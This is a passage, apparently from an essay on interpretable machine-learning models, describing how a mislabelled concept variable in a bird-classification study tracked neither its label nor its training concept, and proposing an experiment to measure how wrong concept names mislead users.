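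In one case in the experiment, the concept's name also changed. Bogani and colleagues trained a variable on the original bird collection's label for a brown crown, meaning the colour of the top of the head, but presented it to participants as "crested head", which they defined as a small tuft of raised feathers. The variable was a poor guide even to the original label. On the test photographs, it responded to 30 per cent of the birds labelled as having a brown crown and about 31 per cent of the others. The paper doesn't analyse how this variable affected people's decisions.

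A model's occasional errors are easier to notice than a wrongly named variable. If a model fails to detect an obviously striped chest, the user can see the mistake. If its "red" variable responds to gloss, every explanation will look correct until a matt red or glossy blue car appears. An experiment could show two groups the same cars, answers and displayed values, with a "red" variable that responds to redness for one group and to gloss for the other. Both groups would then predict the model's answers for matt red and glossy blue cars, and the difference in their accuracy would show how much the wrong name misleads people.
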